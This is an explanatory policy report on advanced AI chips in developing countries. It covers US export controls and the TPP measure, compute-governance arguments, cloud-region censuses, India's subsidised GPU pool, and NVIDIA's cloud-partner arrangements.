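# Advanced AI Chips in Developing Countries: Cloud Partnerships, Export Controls and the Governance of Computing Power

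## What are advanced AI chips, and why do governments care where they are?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the large parallel calculations that train and run artificial intelligence models. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed to draw images on a screen. The American company NVIDIA designs the best-known ones. Companies install AI chips by the thousand in data centres. People in the field call the chips' computing power "compute".

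Chip makers and cloud companies now place advanced AI chips in many countries outside the leading AI powers, including low- and middle-income countries. The United States promotes some of these exports and restricts others, mainly to keep Chinese companies from getting large amounts of computing power. Governments that receive the chips want the computing power, but some worry about depending on foreigners for it.

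### What the chips do

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which store what they have learned as very long lists of numbers. Using one consists mostly of multiplying grids of numbers (matrices) and adding up the products. An accelerator does a great many of these multiplications at once, while an ordinary processor does only a few. One example is NVIDIA's H100, announced in 2022, which news reports and lawyers often use as a unit for counting. The version for large servers has 528 "tensor cores", circuits specialised in matrix arithmetic, and NVIDIA (2022) attributes much of the chip's speed to these cores working in parallel. The cores can also use shorter numbers. Going from 16 bits per number to 8 halves the storage and doubles the operations per second, but loses some precision.

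A leading AI model is far too large for one chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, consists of 175 billion numbers, which take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so holding it requires at least five H100s. Training time is the bigger obstacle. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) knew of no public model whose training had taken 10^26 operations. Training of that size would take one H100 about 3,200 years at its top 16-bit speed. Twenty thousand H100s could in principle finish it in two months, but in practice they would take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from one another.

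Companies put the chips in one building and pay for special wiring to reduce that waiting. Inside a server, H100s exchange data at up to 900 gigabytes a second, seven times the rate of the standard connection. The chips also use a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon had announced would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage and networking.

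Clusters grew to this size because developers kept finding that more compute produced better models. The compute used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months after 2010, while the computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two years or a little more. Developers made up the difference by spending more on chips.

### Training a model and running it

During training, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text, images or other data, and software adjusts the model's numbers until the model predicts that data well. Running the finished model, called inference, means giving it an input and computing an output, such as the answer to a question.

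A single training run takes vastly more compute than a single answer. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a company may need only a few dozen chips to run one copy of a large model. But a popular service has to answer millions of people, so most AI compute goes into running models. Amazon put the share at 90 percent and NVIDIA at 80 to 90 percent, while Google estimated that running models took 60 percent of the energy it used for machine learning. All three estimates describe the years before ChatGPT, so they are a rough guide at best.

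The difference between training and running models mostly helps countries with small AI industries, because running a model that someone else trained takes far fewer chips than training a new one. But it complicates decisions for exporting governments. NVIDIA sells the H100 for both uses, so a government cannot tell from an order for 5,000 chips whether the buyer plans to run models for customers or train a new one.

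### Owning chips, housing them and renting them

A company can get compute by buying chips and running them in its own data centre, as Meta, Google and Amazon do. It can also install its own servers in a colocation site, where the operator supplies space, power and cooling. Or it can rent time on someone else's chips over a network, which is called remote access. Most AI developers use remote access. The largest providers outside China are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, known as "hyperscalers", which run data centres in many countries.

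Suppose an Irish leasing company owns 1,000 H100 chips. A South African cloud company operates them in a data centre near Nairobi and rents them to a software start-up in Vietnam. The owner, operator, host government and user are in four different countries, and each knows and controls something different. The Irish company has the invoices and serial numbers. The South African company can see which account is busy and can shut it off. The start-up knows what the machines are calculating. Kenya's government can inspect the building and read the electricity meter, but it has no obvious way to find out what the calculations are. If the start-up's parent company is in Shanghai, a fifth country is involved, perhaps without anyone in Ireland or Kenya knowing.

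### How the United States measures a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, grades AI chips by a single number, total processing performance (TPP). The measure dates from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the first US controls on AI chips, of October 2022. The formula is short:

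TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

The hard part of calculating TPP is choosing the right speed. NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with an asterisk. According to Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a German university computing service's page on the chip, the asterisk means "with sparsity", and the speed without it is half as high. Sparsity is a shortcut that doubles the chip's speed when many of the model's numbers are zero. Multiplying the halved figure, 1,979, by 8 gives a TPP of about 15,800. The 16-bit figures give the same TPP because the speed is half as high and the bit length is twice as long, so multiplying by the bit length cancels the gain from shorter numbers.

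A press estimate confirms that TPP should be calculated from the lower speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) repeats a calculation by the news site TechCrunch that the 12 million TPP threshold in a US rule of November 2026 equals about 750 H100s. Dividing 12 million by 15,832, the H100's TPP at the lower speed, gives 758. Using the higher, sparse speed would give 379.

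For a group of chips, BIS adds up the individual scores, so the 1,000 chips near Nairobi total about 15.8 million. TPP mainly measures peak arithmetic performance and leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, both of which affect how useful a cluster is for a large model.

### How US export control follows goods abroad

A licence is the government's permission for a particular transaction. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Guidance on reexports, exports from abroad, and transfers (in-country)* (2015), whether a seller needs one depends on the item's classification, its destination, and its end user and end use. If a licence is needed, the chance of getting it depends largely on BIS's review policy for that kind of case. Under a "presumption of denial", the applicant should expect a refusal, while under "case-by-case review", approval is possible. In January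 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips bound for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

An item of US origin stays under American export regulations after it arrives abroad, however many times people resell it. If the Irish owner ships half of its chips from Kenya to Ghana, that is a re-export, a shipment from one foreign country to another, and it may need a US licence even though nobody involved is American. If the owner sells the chips to a Kenyan bank without moving them, it makes an in-country transfer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transfer (in-country)* (2016) defines this as a change in "end use or end user" within one foreign country, so putting the chips to a new use can count as a transfer even if they stay in place under the same owner.

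US export controls can also cover chips made abroad. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes NVIDIA's H100, and a chip could travel from Taiwan to Kenya without entering the United States. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the foreign direct product rules can still bring a product under US control when it comes from an American design, American design software or American-designed factory equipment, even if it contains no American parts. A separate rule covers foreign products with American content. The usual threshold is 25 percent of the product, or 10 percent for sanctioned destinations, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing*.

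Two lists determine most of the hard cases. One is Country Group D:5, which contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Some are poor countries, such as Haiti and South Sudan. The list changes, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) removed Cambodia in February. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules name it separately. For AI chips, BIS looks at headquarters as well as location. If a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country, it is a restricted-country company wherever it does business. The Vietnamese start-up with a parent in Shanghai would therefore be a restricted-country company.

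The Entity List names organisations instead of countries. A supplier usually needs a licence to send a listed party any item covered by the regulations, including ordinary consumer goods. The list had about 3,400 entries in September 2025, some 1,100 of them Chinese, according to Reuters' *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*.

These controls are hard to apply to renting, because no chip moves when the start-up in Vietnam logs in to the machines near Nairobi. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the regulations, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s might therefore still rent them in a third country, although WilmerHale describes the legal position as unsettled.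 The November 2026 rule is meant to close that gap.

### The case for governing AI through its chips

Compute governance means using control over AI chips and data centres, or information about them, to steer how people develop and use AI. Sastry and colleagues make the case for it at length. Five of the nineteen authors then worked at OpenAI, one of the largest users of compute, and the group did not agree on which measures would be desirable.

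They start by comparing chips with the other inputs to AI. Anyone who obtains a published algorithm, a data set or a trained model's file can copy it for almost nothing. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. A chip is different because it is a physical object, and nobody else can use its capacity while one person is using it.

Large clusters are therefore detectable. They fill buildings as big as several football fields, need permits and draw tens of megawatts. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Satellite pictures don't show what work goes on inside, though, and most big data centres hold general-purpose machines. The second property is that chips are excludable, which means that whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it, in the last resort by unplugging the network cable.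 Once the chips are in Kenya, the operator there can lock out a customer directly, while the American government has to work through law, pressure or persuasion.

Compute can also be quantified, unlike a research team's talent, because inspectors can count chips and look up their specifications. And few firms make the chips. In early 2024, NVIDIA had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs. TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced. Most of Washington's leverage comes from this concentration, and it is strongest before the chips are sold. The concentration could change, however.

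Sastry and colleagues see three uses for these properties: visibility, allocation and enforcement. Visibility means knowing who is building and running advanced AI. A government might keep a register of chips, or require cloud companies to check who their customers are and report very large jobs. Allocation means deciding who gets compute, for instance by subsidising university researchers or by spreading capacity across countries, which now have very unequal shares. Enforcement means acting against those who break the rules. A cloud company can cut off a customer, and under more speculative proposals, chips would not work in oversized clusters or without digital signatures from several parties.

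Host governments also care where chips are, because a country that relies on data centres abroad, or on foreign-owned ones at home, may be exposed to spying, sabotage, price rises and political interference. Buying credits from the big cloud companies is quicker than building public capacity, but it strengthens those companies and the countries they come from. This choice is arguably especially stark for every country except the United States and China.

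Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that governing AI through computing power has weaknesses. Better algorithms reach a given level of ability with less compute each year, and better hardware makes each operation cheaper. NVIDIA's page for the H100 cites April 2026 benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis, in which running one open model cost about 9 cents per million tokens (fragments of words) on an H100 and about 2 cents on the newer B200. If developers also learn to split training runs across many small sites, the clusters will become harder to spot. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable systems will still need the most compute, so the few leading developers will remain visible. This is a reasonable answer to concerns about those developers, but it does much less to address the risk that more and more people will be able to reach a fixed level of danger.

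Some harmful uses may not need a large cluster. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundredth of the training compute of GPT-4, and some researchers expect that specialised models like it could be dangerous in biology. Researchers have also used one GPU and 200 dollars to remove the safety training from a version of Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta.

Controls also lead to evasion, and by 2024 buyers were already smuggling chips and renting compute to get around the American controls on China. Over a longer period, denying China access gives it stronger reasons to build a supply chain without American firms, which would leave Washington with less to control. Monitoring carries risks even where it works. Reports on cloud customers can expose private data and trade secrets, and a government with the power to grant or withhold compute could use it to protect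 favoured companies or suppress dissent. For these reasons, Sastry and colleagues want compute controls to apply only to industrial-scale computing, with legal safeguards and periodic review of which chips they cover.

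## How much advanced computing power do developing countries have, and who uses it?

Nobody publishes a full count of AI chips by country. Cloud companies keep their numbers secret, and owners of private clusters often disclose nothing. Researchers therefore rely on what they can see from outside, such as where cloud companies rent out AI chips, how much power data centres can draw, or which clusters companies have announced. By all these measures, developing countries other than China have a small share of the world's compute, and a few of them have most of it.

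### Counting cloud regions

The first detailed count by country is in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024). In October 2023, the researchers checked the websites and customer menus of six cloud companies (Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent). They listed every cloud region (a group of linked data centres in one area) and noted which of five NVIDIA chips customers could rent there. Only three of the five were available anywhere, the H100, the A100 (2020) and the V100 (2017).

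Researchers found 187 cloud regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the AI chips they looked for, which leaves more than 160 countries with no such region. The United States and China had 49 of the 101. Only nine regions offered the H100, eight of them in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted countries by the best chip on offer. They treated the A100 and H100 as suitable for training models, and the V100 as too slow for most training but good enough for running them. Apart from the United States and China, 15 countries had chips suitable for training, which the researchers call the "Compute North". India was the only developing country among them. Another 13 countries had only the V100 and form the "Compute South". The rest of the world is the "Compute Desert". India is a lower-middle-income country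 and had three regions with AI chips, so the paper's claim that the desert contains every low-income and lower-middle-income country is wrong.

The table gives the October 2023 figures for some of the developing countries in the census.

| Country | Cloud regions | Regions with AI chips | Best chip on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 9 | 3 | A100 |
| Indonesia | 5 | 2 | V100 |
| Thailand | 3 | 2 | V100 |
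| Malaysia | 1 | 1 | V100 |
| Philippines | 1 | 0 | none |
| Mexico | 2 | 2 | V100 |
| Brazil | 5 | 1 | V100 |
| Argentina | 1 | 1 | V100 |
| Peru | 1 | 1 | V100 |
| South Africa | 3 | 1 | V100 |

With Turkey, which had one region, the developing countries outside China had 15 of the 101 regions with AI chips.

The same researchers repeated the census in 2025 and added three European companies. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 cloud regions, 132 of which had AI accelerators. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, of which 24 had chips suitable for training and nine had chips that could only run models. Brazil was the only country in South America with AI accelerators, and South Africa the only one in Africa. The 2023 census had also found V100s in Argentina, Chile and Peru. Cloud companies may have withdrawn those old chips, or the researchers may have counted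 different ones, so comparing the two censuses is a poor way to measure change over time.

A larger problem is that a region with a few dozen chips counts the same as one with 20,000. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of them at large cloud companies, and none would or could give chip numbers. The experts generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere. If so, counting regions makes the gap look smaller than it is. But the censuses also leave out small local cloud companies, which matters a good deal for India.

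The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, worked on the method with Oxford researchers and describes it in *The geography of AI compute*. It has since automated the count with software that queries the cloud companies' systems and grades each "availability zone", a smaller unit within a region, on a four-step scale. The A100 and H100 are in the top tier. The V100 is in the second tier, which is for running models and for fine-tuning (adjusting a finished model with extra data). Each zone gets the grade of its best chip, and the OECD warns that the data still do not show how many chips there are.

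### Three levels of control

Knowing where a chip is located reveals little about who controls it. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025), the paper behind the second census, therefore separates three questions: how much AI compute is located in a country, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips.

South Africa qualifies only at the first level, because it has AI compute on its territory. The cloud companies in the census that provide it are foreign, and the chips come overwhelmingly from foreign designers, mainly NVIDIA. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify at the second level. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions with accelerators, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*.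 The European countries do not qualify at the third level because Europe has no AI accelerators of its own. The United States qualifies at all three, although its chip designers rely on factories in Taiwan.

A country faces different kinds of outside pressure at each level. South Africa's government can send inspectors to a data centre in Johannesburg. But if an American company runs it, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American investigators obtain a warrant for data stored there, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues think China's National Intelligence Law may have a similar reach. A country that sets up its own cloud company reduces that exposure but still needs foreign chips, so export controls can affect it.

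Many governments are in this last position. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tracks 185 government-backed AI projects worldwide in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. NVIDIA supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. More than three-fifths of all the projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one. CNAS concludes that a national data centre moves a country's dependence on American technology from one layer to another. That seems right, though the layers aren't equally risky. A cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes, but a chip a country already owns will normally keep working after its supplier stops selling.

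### Regional shares

The research group Epoch AI has the most detailed public data on chip numbers, but its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) sorts the chips by owner. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. An Amazon chip in Mumbai counts as Amazon's, so these figures can't show how much compute India has.

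Epoch AI also keeps a list of large clusters, 482 of which have a known location and performance. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* used the list to estimate that the United States has 77.6 percent of computing power and China has 10.8 percent. That leaves under 12 percent for everyone else, including Europe, Japan and the Gulf states. The list omits clusters that their owners keep secret, which could be in any country.

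According to the World Bank's *Compute* (2025), in June 2025 low- and middle-income countries other than China had 65 percent of the world's people and 19 percent of its economic output. They had 16 percent of the power capacity in colocation data centres, most of it presumably for ordinary servers, but only about 1 percent of the computing power of the world's 500 fastest listed supercomputers. Neither measure counts AI chips directly, but the gap suggests that developing countries are much further behind in advanced computing than in data centres generally. Low-income countries had less than 0.1 percent of the colocation capacity.

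*Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (Agbeyangi and Lukose, 2026) cites an industry directory that lists about 256 data centres in Africa, fewer than half as many as in Britain. South Africa has 64, Nigeria 28, Kenya 19, Morocco 14 and Egypt 13. The paper also cites a source that gives a total of just over 140, probably because it leaves out smaller sites. Either way, Agbeyangi and Lukose put Africa's share of the world's data centres below 1 percent. They did not count accelerators, so their figures are at best an upper limit on how many data centres could hold AI chips.

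Some of Africa's newest chips fall outside the Oxford censuses because a regional company owns them. Cassava Technologies, for instance, received 3,000 NVIDIA GPUs for a site in South Africa in 2025. Universities have far less computing power. The University of Cape Town is using a grant of about $4.2 million to build a shared system for African researchers. CNAS lists the system's target as 100 users in its first year and 300 by its third.

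Reports on African AI often repeat that only 5 percent of the continent's AI practitioners have the compute they need. Intelligent CIO Africa's *NVIDIA and Cassava Technologies launch US$700m AI data centre rollout across Africa* attributes the figure to the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). It also reports that a fifth of them, or 1 percent of all practitioners, have GPUs on their own premises. The article does not name the UNDP publication or explain who counted as a practitioner, how many people answered, or how much compute was considered enough. As worded, the figure measures people's access to compute, so it would not show that Africa has 5 percent of the chips it needs. It could reflect a lack of chips nearby or a lack of money to rent chips elsewhere. The figure needs to be traceable to a survey before anyone bases policy on it.

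**South-East Asia and Latin America.** Construction has been much faster here. *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026) lists Malaysia and Indonesia as the leaders in new Asian data centres after China, and Brazil and Mexico as the main hubs in Latin America. Across all developing and emerging economies, investment in data centres rose from about $6 billion in 2015 to a peak of $31 billion in 2024. The recent figures include planned projects, and Aykut and colleagues warn that some may never be completed. A data centre's location also doesn't show who uses it. In Malaysia, for example, Chinese companies are a large source of demand.

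The announced build-out is much larger. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists projects of a gigawatt or more that total 5 gigawatts in India and 2.5 in Brazil. Five gigawatts would power about 200 clusters the size of Amazon's announced 20,000-H100 cluster. Even so, the forecast projects that all countries outside the United States, China and Europe, including the Gulf states, Japan, South Korea and Canada, will together have only about 11 percent of the world's AI compute by the end of the decade.

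None of these sources shows how heavily the chips are used. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, note that public records rarely include a complete inventory of private clusters or show how fully their owners use them. They also warn against treating an ordinary cloud region as a large AI cluster, an easy mistake to make with maps of cloud regions.

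### Do local chips matter if people can use AI over the internet?

People mostly don't need AI chips in their own country for everyday use of AI, because a chatbot used in Lagos can run on chips in Virginia. ORF America's *Global AI* lists India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria among the countries with the largest and fastest-growing numbers of users of leading AI systems. Nigeria had no AI region in either Oxford census.

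Training doesn't require nearby chips either. The developer sends the data once, waits for weeks and downloads the result. People interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues said developers could usually train in American cloud regions without a significant loss of performance. They said this was one reason the best chips stayed in the United States, because cloud companies get more out of the same chips at a few very large sites than spread around the world.

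Distance matters more for services that must respond at once. Light in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip between Nairobi and western Europe, roughly 6,500 kilometres each way, takes at least 65 milliseconds, and real networks are slower. Hardly anyone would notice this delay in a chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer. But it can spoil a voice assistant that exchanges many messages with the server, and the World Bank also mentions live speech recognition and robot control. These examples are plausible, but neither the World Bank nor the Oxford interviewees measured how much business or quality a service loses.

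Many people can't use remote AI because they lack an adequate or affordable internet connection. Installing new GPUs in Nairobi would not help people who can't afford the data to use them. Only 36 percent of Africans used the internet in 2025, compared with 74 percent of people worldwide, and in 2023 a gigabyte of mobile data cost about 5 percent of average monthly income.

Data rules are a stronger reason for having local chips. If a hospital or ministry is not allowed to send records abroad, it cannot use a cheaper data centre in another country to process them. One of the Oxford interviewees said that some European organisations already needed to train large models on data that could not leave Europe. But governments can sometimes keep legal control of their data without local hardware. Estonia keeps backups of important state data on its own machines in Luxembourg, which gives the site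 the same legal protection as an embassy. The World Bank suggests that small countries consider such "data embassies" or share regional data centres.

Computing power could be cheaper to rent locally or abroad. Large foreign data centres have lower costs per chip, but a local one may save on data transfer and foreign currency. The Kenyan start-ups Qhala and Amini work at night, when overseas capacity is cheaper to rent, according to The Decoder, citing a New York Times report. More chips in Kenya would help them only if the local price were lower. That is far from certain, because the World Bank lists unreliable or expensive electricity and weak local demand among the main obstacles to data centres in developing countries. Weak demand can raise prices because a half-empty data centre has to charge more per hour or lose money.

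The remaining argument for domestic chips is security of supply, since a country that rents all its computing power abroad can lose access to it. Chips at home reduce this risk, though how much depends on who owns and operates them. This is a good reason for a government to want enough local computing power for essential services, but it doesn't mean every country needs enough to train its own large models.

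### The cost of training a national model

Some governments still want their own model, one that handles local languages and law well and that public bodies can inspect. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) estimates what this would take in Brazil and Mexico. The estimates are for a model about the size of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, trained with 3 × 10^24 operations. They compare H100s with older A100s, and 90-day training runs with 150-day ones.

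The number of chips follows from one formula:

chips = total operations ÷ (training time in seconds × top speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved)

Malagon and colleagues assumed that the chips would reach 55.2 percent of their top speed. At that rate, a 90-day run would need about 350 H100s or 2,240 A100s. They put the cost of hardware and electricity at 8 to 14 million dollars with H100s and 19 to 33 million with A100s. Electricity is a small part of this, since the H100 run would use about 893 megawatt-hours, which costs less than 100,000 dollars in either country. The H100 cluster would draw about 0.4 megawatts, little enough for an ordinary industrial site, while the A100 cluster would draw about 1.5 megawatts and might need extra permits. All the options would cost less than the study's limit of 52 million dollars.

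The study's arithmetic has some errors. The text lists 350 H100s for the 150-day run, but the formula gives about 210. The study applies a 16 percent import duty in Brazil and none in Mexico, yet its cost table makes the same H100 cluster slightly cheaper in Brazil. With the duty included, the 90-day version should cost about 2 million dollars more in Brazil than in Mexico.

The assumed speed is a more serious problem. A 90-day run on 350 H100s provides about 756,000 chip-hours. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train V3, a figure Prabhakar and colleagues also cite. It used H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. At DeepSeek's pace, a 90-day run would take about 1,290 chips, which would cost 55 million dollars in Mexico at the study's own prices, over the limit. A 150-day run would need about 775 chips and cost 33 million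 dollars. That supports the study's advice to accept slower training, but the job is several times more expensive than the headline figure.

The corrected cost still excludes staff, data, failed experiments and the chips needed to run the finished model for the public. Even so, Brazil or Mexico could afford a few tens of millions of dollars. It is much less clear that they should buy the chips. Renting 2.788 million chip-hours would cost 7 to 8.4 million dollars at 2.50 to 3 dollars per hour, the world price that India's IT minister quoted in 2025. Buying makes sense mainly if the government has enough other work to keep the cluster in use for years afterwards.

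### India's subsidised chips

India has gone further than most developing countries in trying to solve this problem with public money. In 2024 its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a programme of 103.7 billion rupees (about 1.2 billion dollars). Under the programme, private companies buy and run the chips, while the government agrees prices with them and pays part of the bill for approved Indian users.

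The pool has grown quickly. The first target was 10,000 GPUs. About 17,300 were in place by June 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*, and a minister told parliament in March 2026 that the total was 38,231. The most recent figure is more than 45,000 by June 2026, according to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. That is a little over twice as many chips as in Amazon's H100 cluster, but the pool includes Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google products as well as NVIDIA's, and many are much weaker than an H100.

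The government advertises a price of about 65 rupees per GPU-hour, or roughly 75 US cents at the 2025 exchange rate, but top chips cost more. In the official price list from May 2025, as compiled by the website veda.ng, 65 rupees was close to the price of basic models, while an H100 cost 153 rupees an hour on demand and a newer B200 cost 323. The usual subsidy is 40 percent, so an approved user would pay about 92 rupees for the H100, or a little over a dollar. This is less than half the world price that the minister quoted. The government covers the full cost of compute for developers of large general-purpose models, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

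Government bodies are the largest group of users by number of projects. Of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, 78 belonged to government bodies and 46 to start-ups and small businesses, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). By August, 237 projects had been approved for a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). That is enough to run only about 1,060 chips continuously for a year.

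But the government must have approved more than 9.3 million hours of use. IndiaAI's own list, *Number of Our Users*, puts the total subsidy at 13.3 billion rupees. Even at the full price of a B200, this would pay for about 41 million hours. Most of the money has probably gone to developers of large models, who get their compute free and whom the government seems to count separately.

Other figures also suggest that many of the chips are idle. veda.ng relays an Economic Times report on a letter from IndiaAI to the cloud companies. According to the letter, the companies had committed 33,099 GPUs to the programme. The government had assigned 12,638 of these to projects, and users were running 7,418, or 22 percent of the total committed. The companies can rent unassigned chips to other customers, so some of those may have been in use. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer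 compute capacity to global firms* (October 2026) reported that the companies would probably look for customers abroad.

The programme has produced some models. The Financial Express reports that in 2026 the government presented EKA-1, a model with 26 billion parameters (learned numbers) trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token. If EKA-1 uses all its parameters for every token, its training took about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, or 40 percent of the budget in the Brazil and Mexico study. So an Indian company has already done something close to what that study proposed. Two smaller models came out at the same time, and their developer trained them on Google's cloud with Google's own chips.

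In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, published in the Indian newspaper *The Pioneer*, Sahdev (2026) argues that the government is spending too much on compute. Compute takes up over 40 percent of the mission's budget, yet chips lose their value within a few years, and competition makes computing cheaper without any help from India. Sahdev would rather fund data in India's many languages, which no foreign company is likely to collect as thoroughly. The argument is weaker for start-ups that need chips this year and can't wait for prices to fall. But if only about a fifth of the committed chips were in use, adding more is unlikely to be the most urgent way to help Indian developers.

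## How do chip makers and cloud companies bring the chips in?

A data centre with 1,000 advanced AI chips can cost around $60 million before it has any customers, so every project needs a backer willing to risk the money. The backer may be a hyperscaler, a local cloud company, a government or an investor from a third country, and the choice of backer affects who controls the chips afterwards.

The table shows the usual pattern for four kinds of deal. Contracts vary, and some projects combine two of them.

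| Deal | Who pays | Who owns the chips | Who operates them | Who sells the capacity | Who can cut off a user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler's own region | The hyperscaler | The hyperscaler | The hyperscaler | The hyperscaler | The hyperscaler |
| Local cloud partner | The local company and its investors | Usually the local company | The local company | The local company | The local company |
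| State-backed national project | The government, private companies or both | A private company or a public body | Usually a private company | The operator, often at prices agreed with the government | The operator, and the government if the contract allows it |
| Third-country intermediary | The intermediary and investors it finds | The intermediary or its cloud partner | Often a hyperscaler | Often a hyperscaler | Whoever runs the cloud software |

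Chip makers and governments have power over the chips, as well as operators. A chip maker or the US government can block new supplies, and the host government can shut down machines already in use by closing the building or cutting off its electricity. But its own hospitals and ministries would then lose access to the machines, along with all other users.

### A hyperscaler's own region

A hyperscaler that opens a cloud region in a country pays for the chips itself, installs them in buildings that it owns or leases, and sells the capacity through the same website it uses everywhere else. The host country gets modern computing without raising the capital, but it usually has to provide land, permits and a grid connection. It has little say over which chips arrive or what they cost to rent.

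India has attracted some of the largest promises of this kind. In December 2025, Microsoft said it would invest $17.5 billion there over four years and open a new cloud region in Hyderabad in mid-2026. Two months earlier, Google had said it would invest $15 billion over five years in an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, with the Indian companies Adani and Airtel as partners. So even a hyperscaler may want local firms to handle construction, power or cables.

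These sums are budgets, and nobody can convert them into a number of chips. Microsoft's total also covers training for workers and running costs.

### What NVIDIA asks of its partners

Hyperscalers have not put advanced chips in most developing countries, and NVIDIA reaches many of these markets through smaller companies. It organises them in the NVIDIA Partner Network, whose members include distributors, server makers, data-centre operators and suppliers of cooling equipment. A company that rents out computing power joins as an NVIDIA Cloud Partner, which NVIDIA defines as a firm whose main business is hosted software and services that use its products.

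The network has up to three levels of membership. Registered partners invest in sales and technical training and get access to marketing tools. Preferred partners also work towards revenue targets and other goals in return for more benefits. Elite partners have the closest relationship with NVIDIA. Companies apparently need an invitation to join. In the NVIDIA forum thread *How to Become an NPN Partner*, an AI developer asked about joining and was told that NVIDIA invites its partners.

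The technical side has more influence on what equipment is installed. NVIDIA gives its cloud partners a reference architecture, a blueprint for a data centre that can handle large AI models. It is meant to save partners time and money and make sure that the parts work together. Partners that follow it closely can get a further, invitation-only status called Reference Platform. NVIDIA also runs benchmarks and gives the label "Exemplar Cloud" to services that pass them.

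NVIDIA's documents leave ownership and daily control with the cloud partner. *Inference Provider Platform Requirements on GB300 NVL72 for NCPs* covers companies that rent a cluster to run AI models for their own customers. In this arrangement, the cloud partner owns and operates the underlying system, and the tenant owns the software it installs on top. The document doesn't describe NVIDIA as able to lock anyone out.

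But NVIDIA still has considerable influence, because partners need its next generation of chips. According to The Business Times' *South-east Asia has lost Nvidia's best salesman*, official partner status gave the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed priority access to chips. Megaspeed later came under investigation over its server purchases. The blueprint also makes it harder for partners to change supplier. NVIDIA describes their services as a full package of its GPUs, networking and software, so a partner that switched would have to replace much more than the processors.

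In 2026 NVIDIA began to use this influence to limit who gets the computing power. South-East Asian companies must now accept tracking through its Fleet Intelligence software to become cloud partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, and NVIDIA has cut its list of approved Asian buyers by more than half. It has also reportedly told cloud companies to keep Chinese customers below half of their business in new contracts. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* describes these instructions as verbal, which makes it hard for partners to know exactly what is required.

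### Cassava Technologies

Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean telecoms billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, is the best-documented local partner in Africa. It already had much of what an AI cloud needs besides chips. Its subsidiary Africa Data Centres runs data centres, and another, Liquid Intelligent Technologies, operates more than 116,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, as Musonza (2026) reports in *Strive Masiyiwa's Cassava Technologies Seeks $1B for African AI Hubs*.

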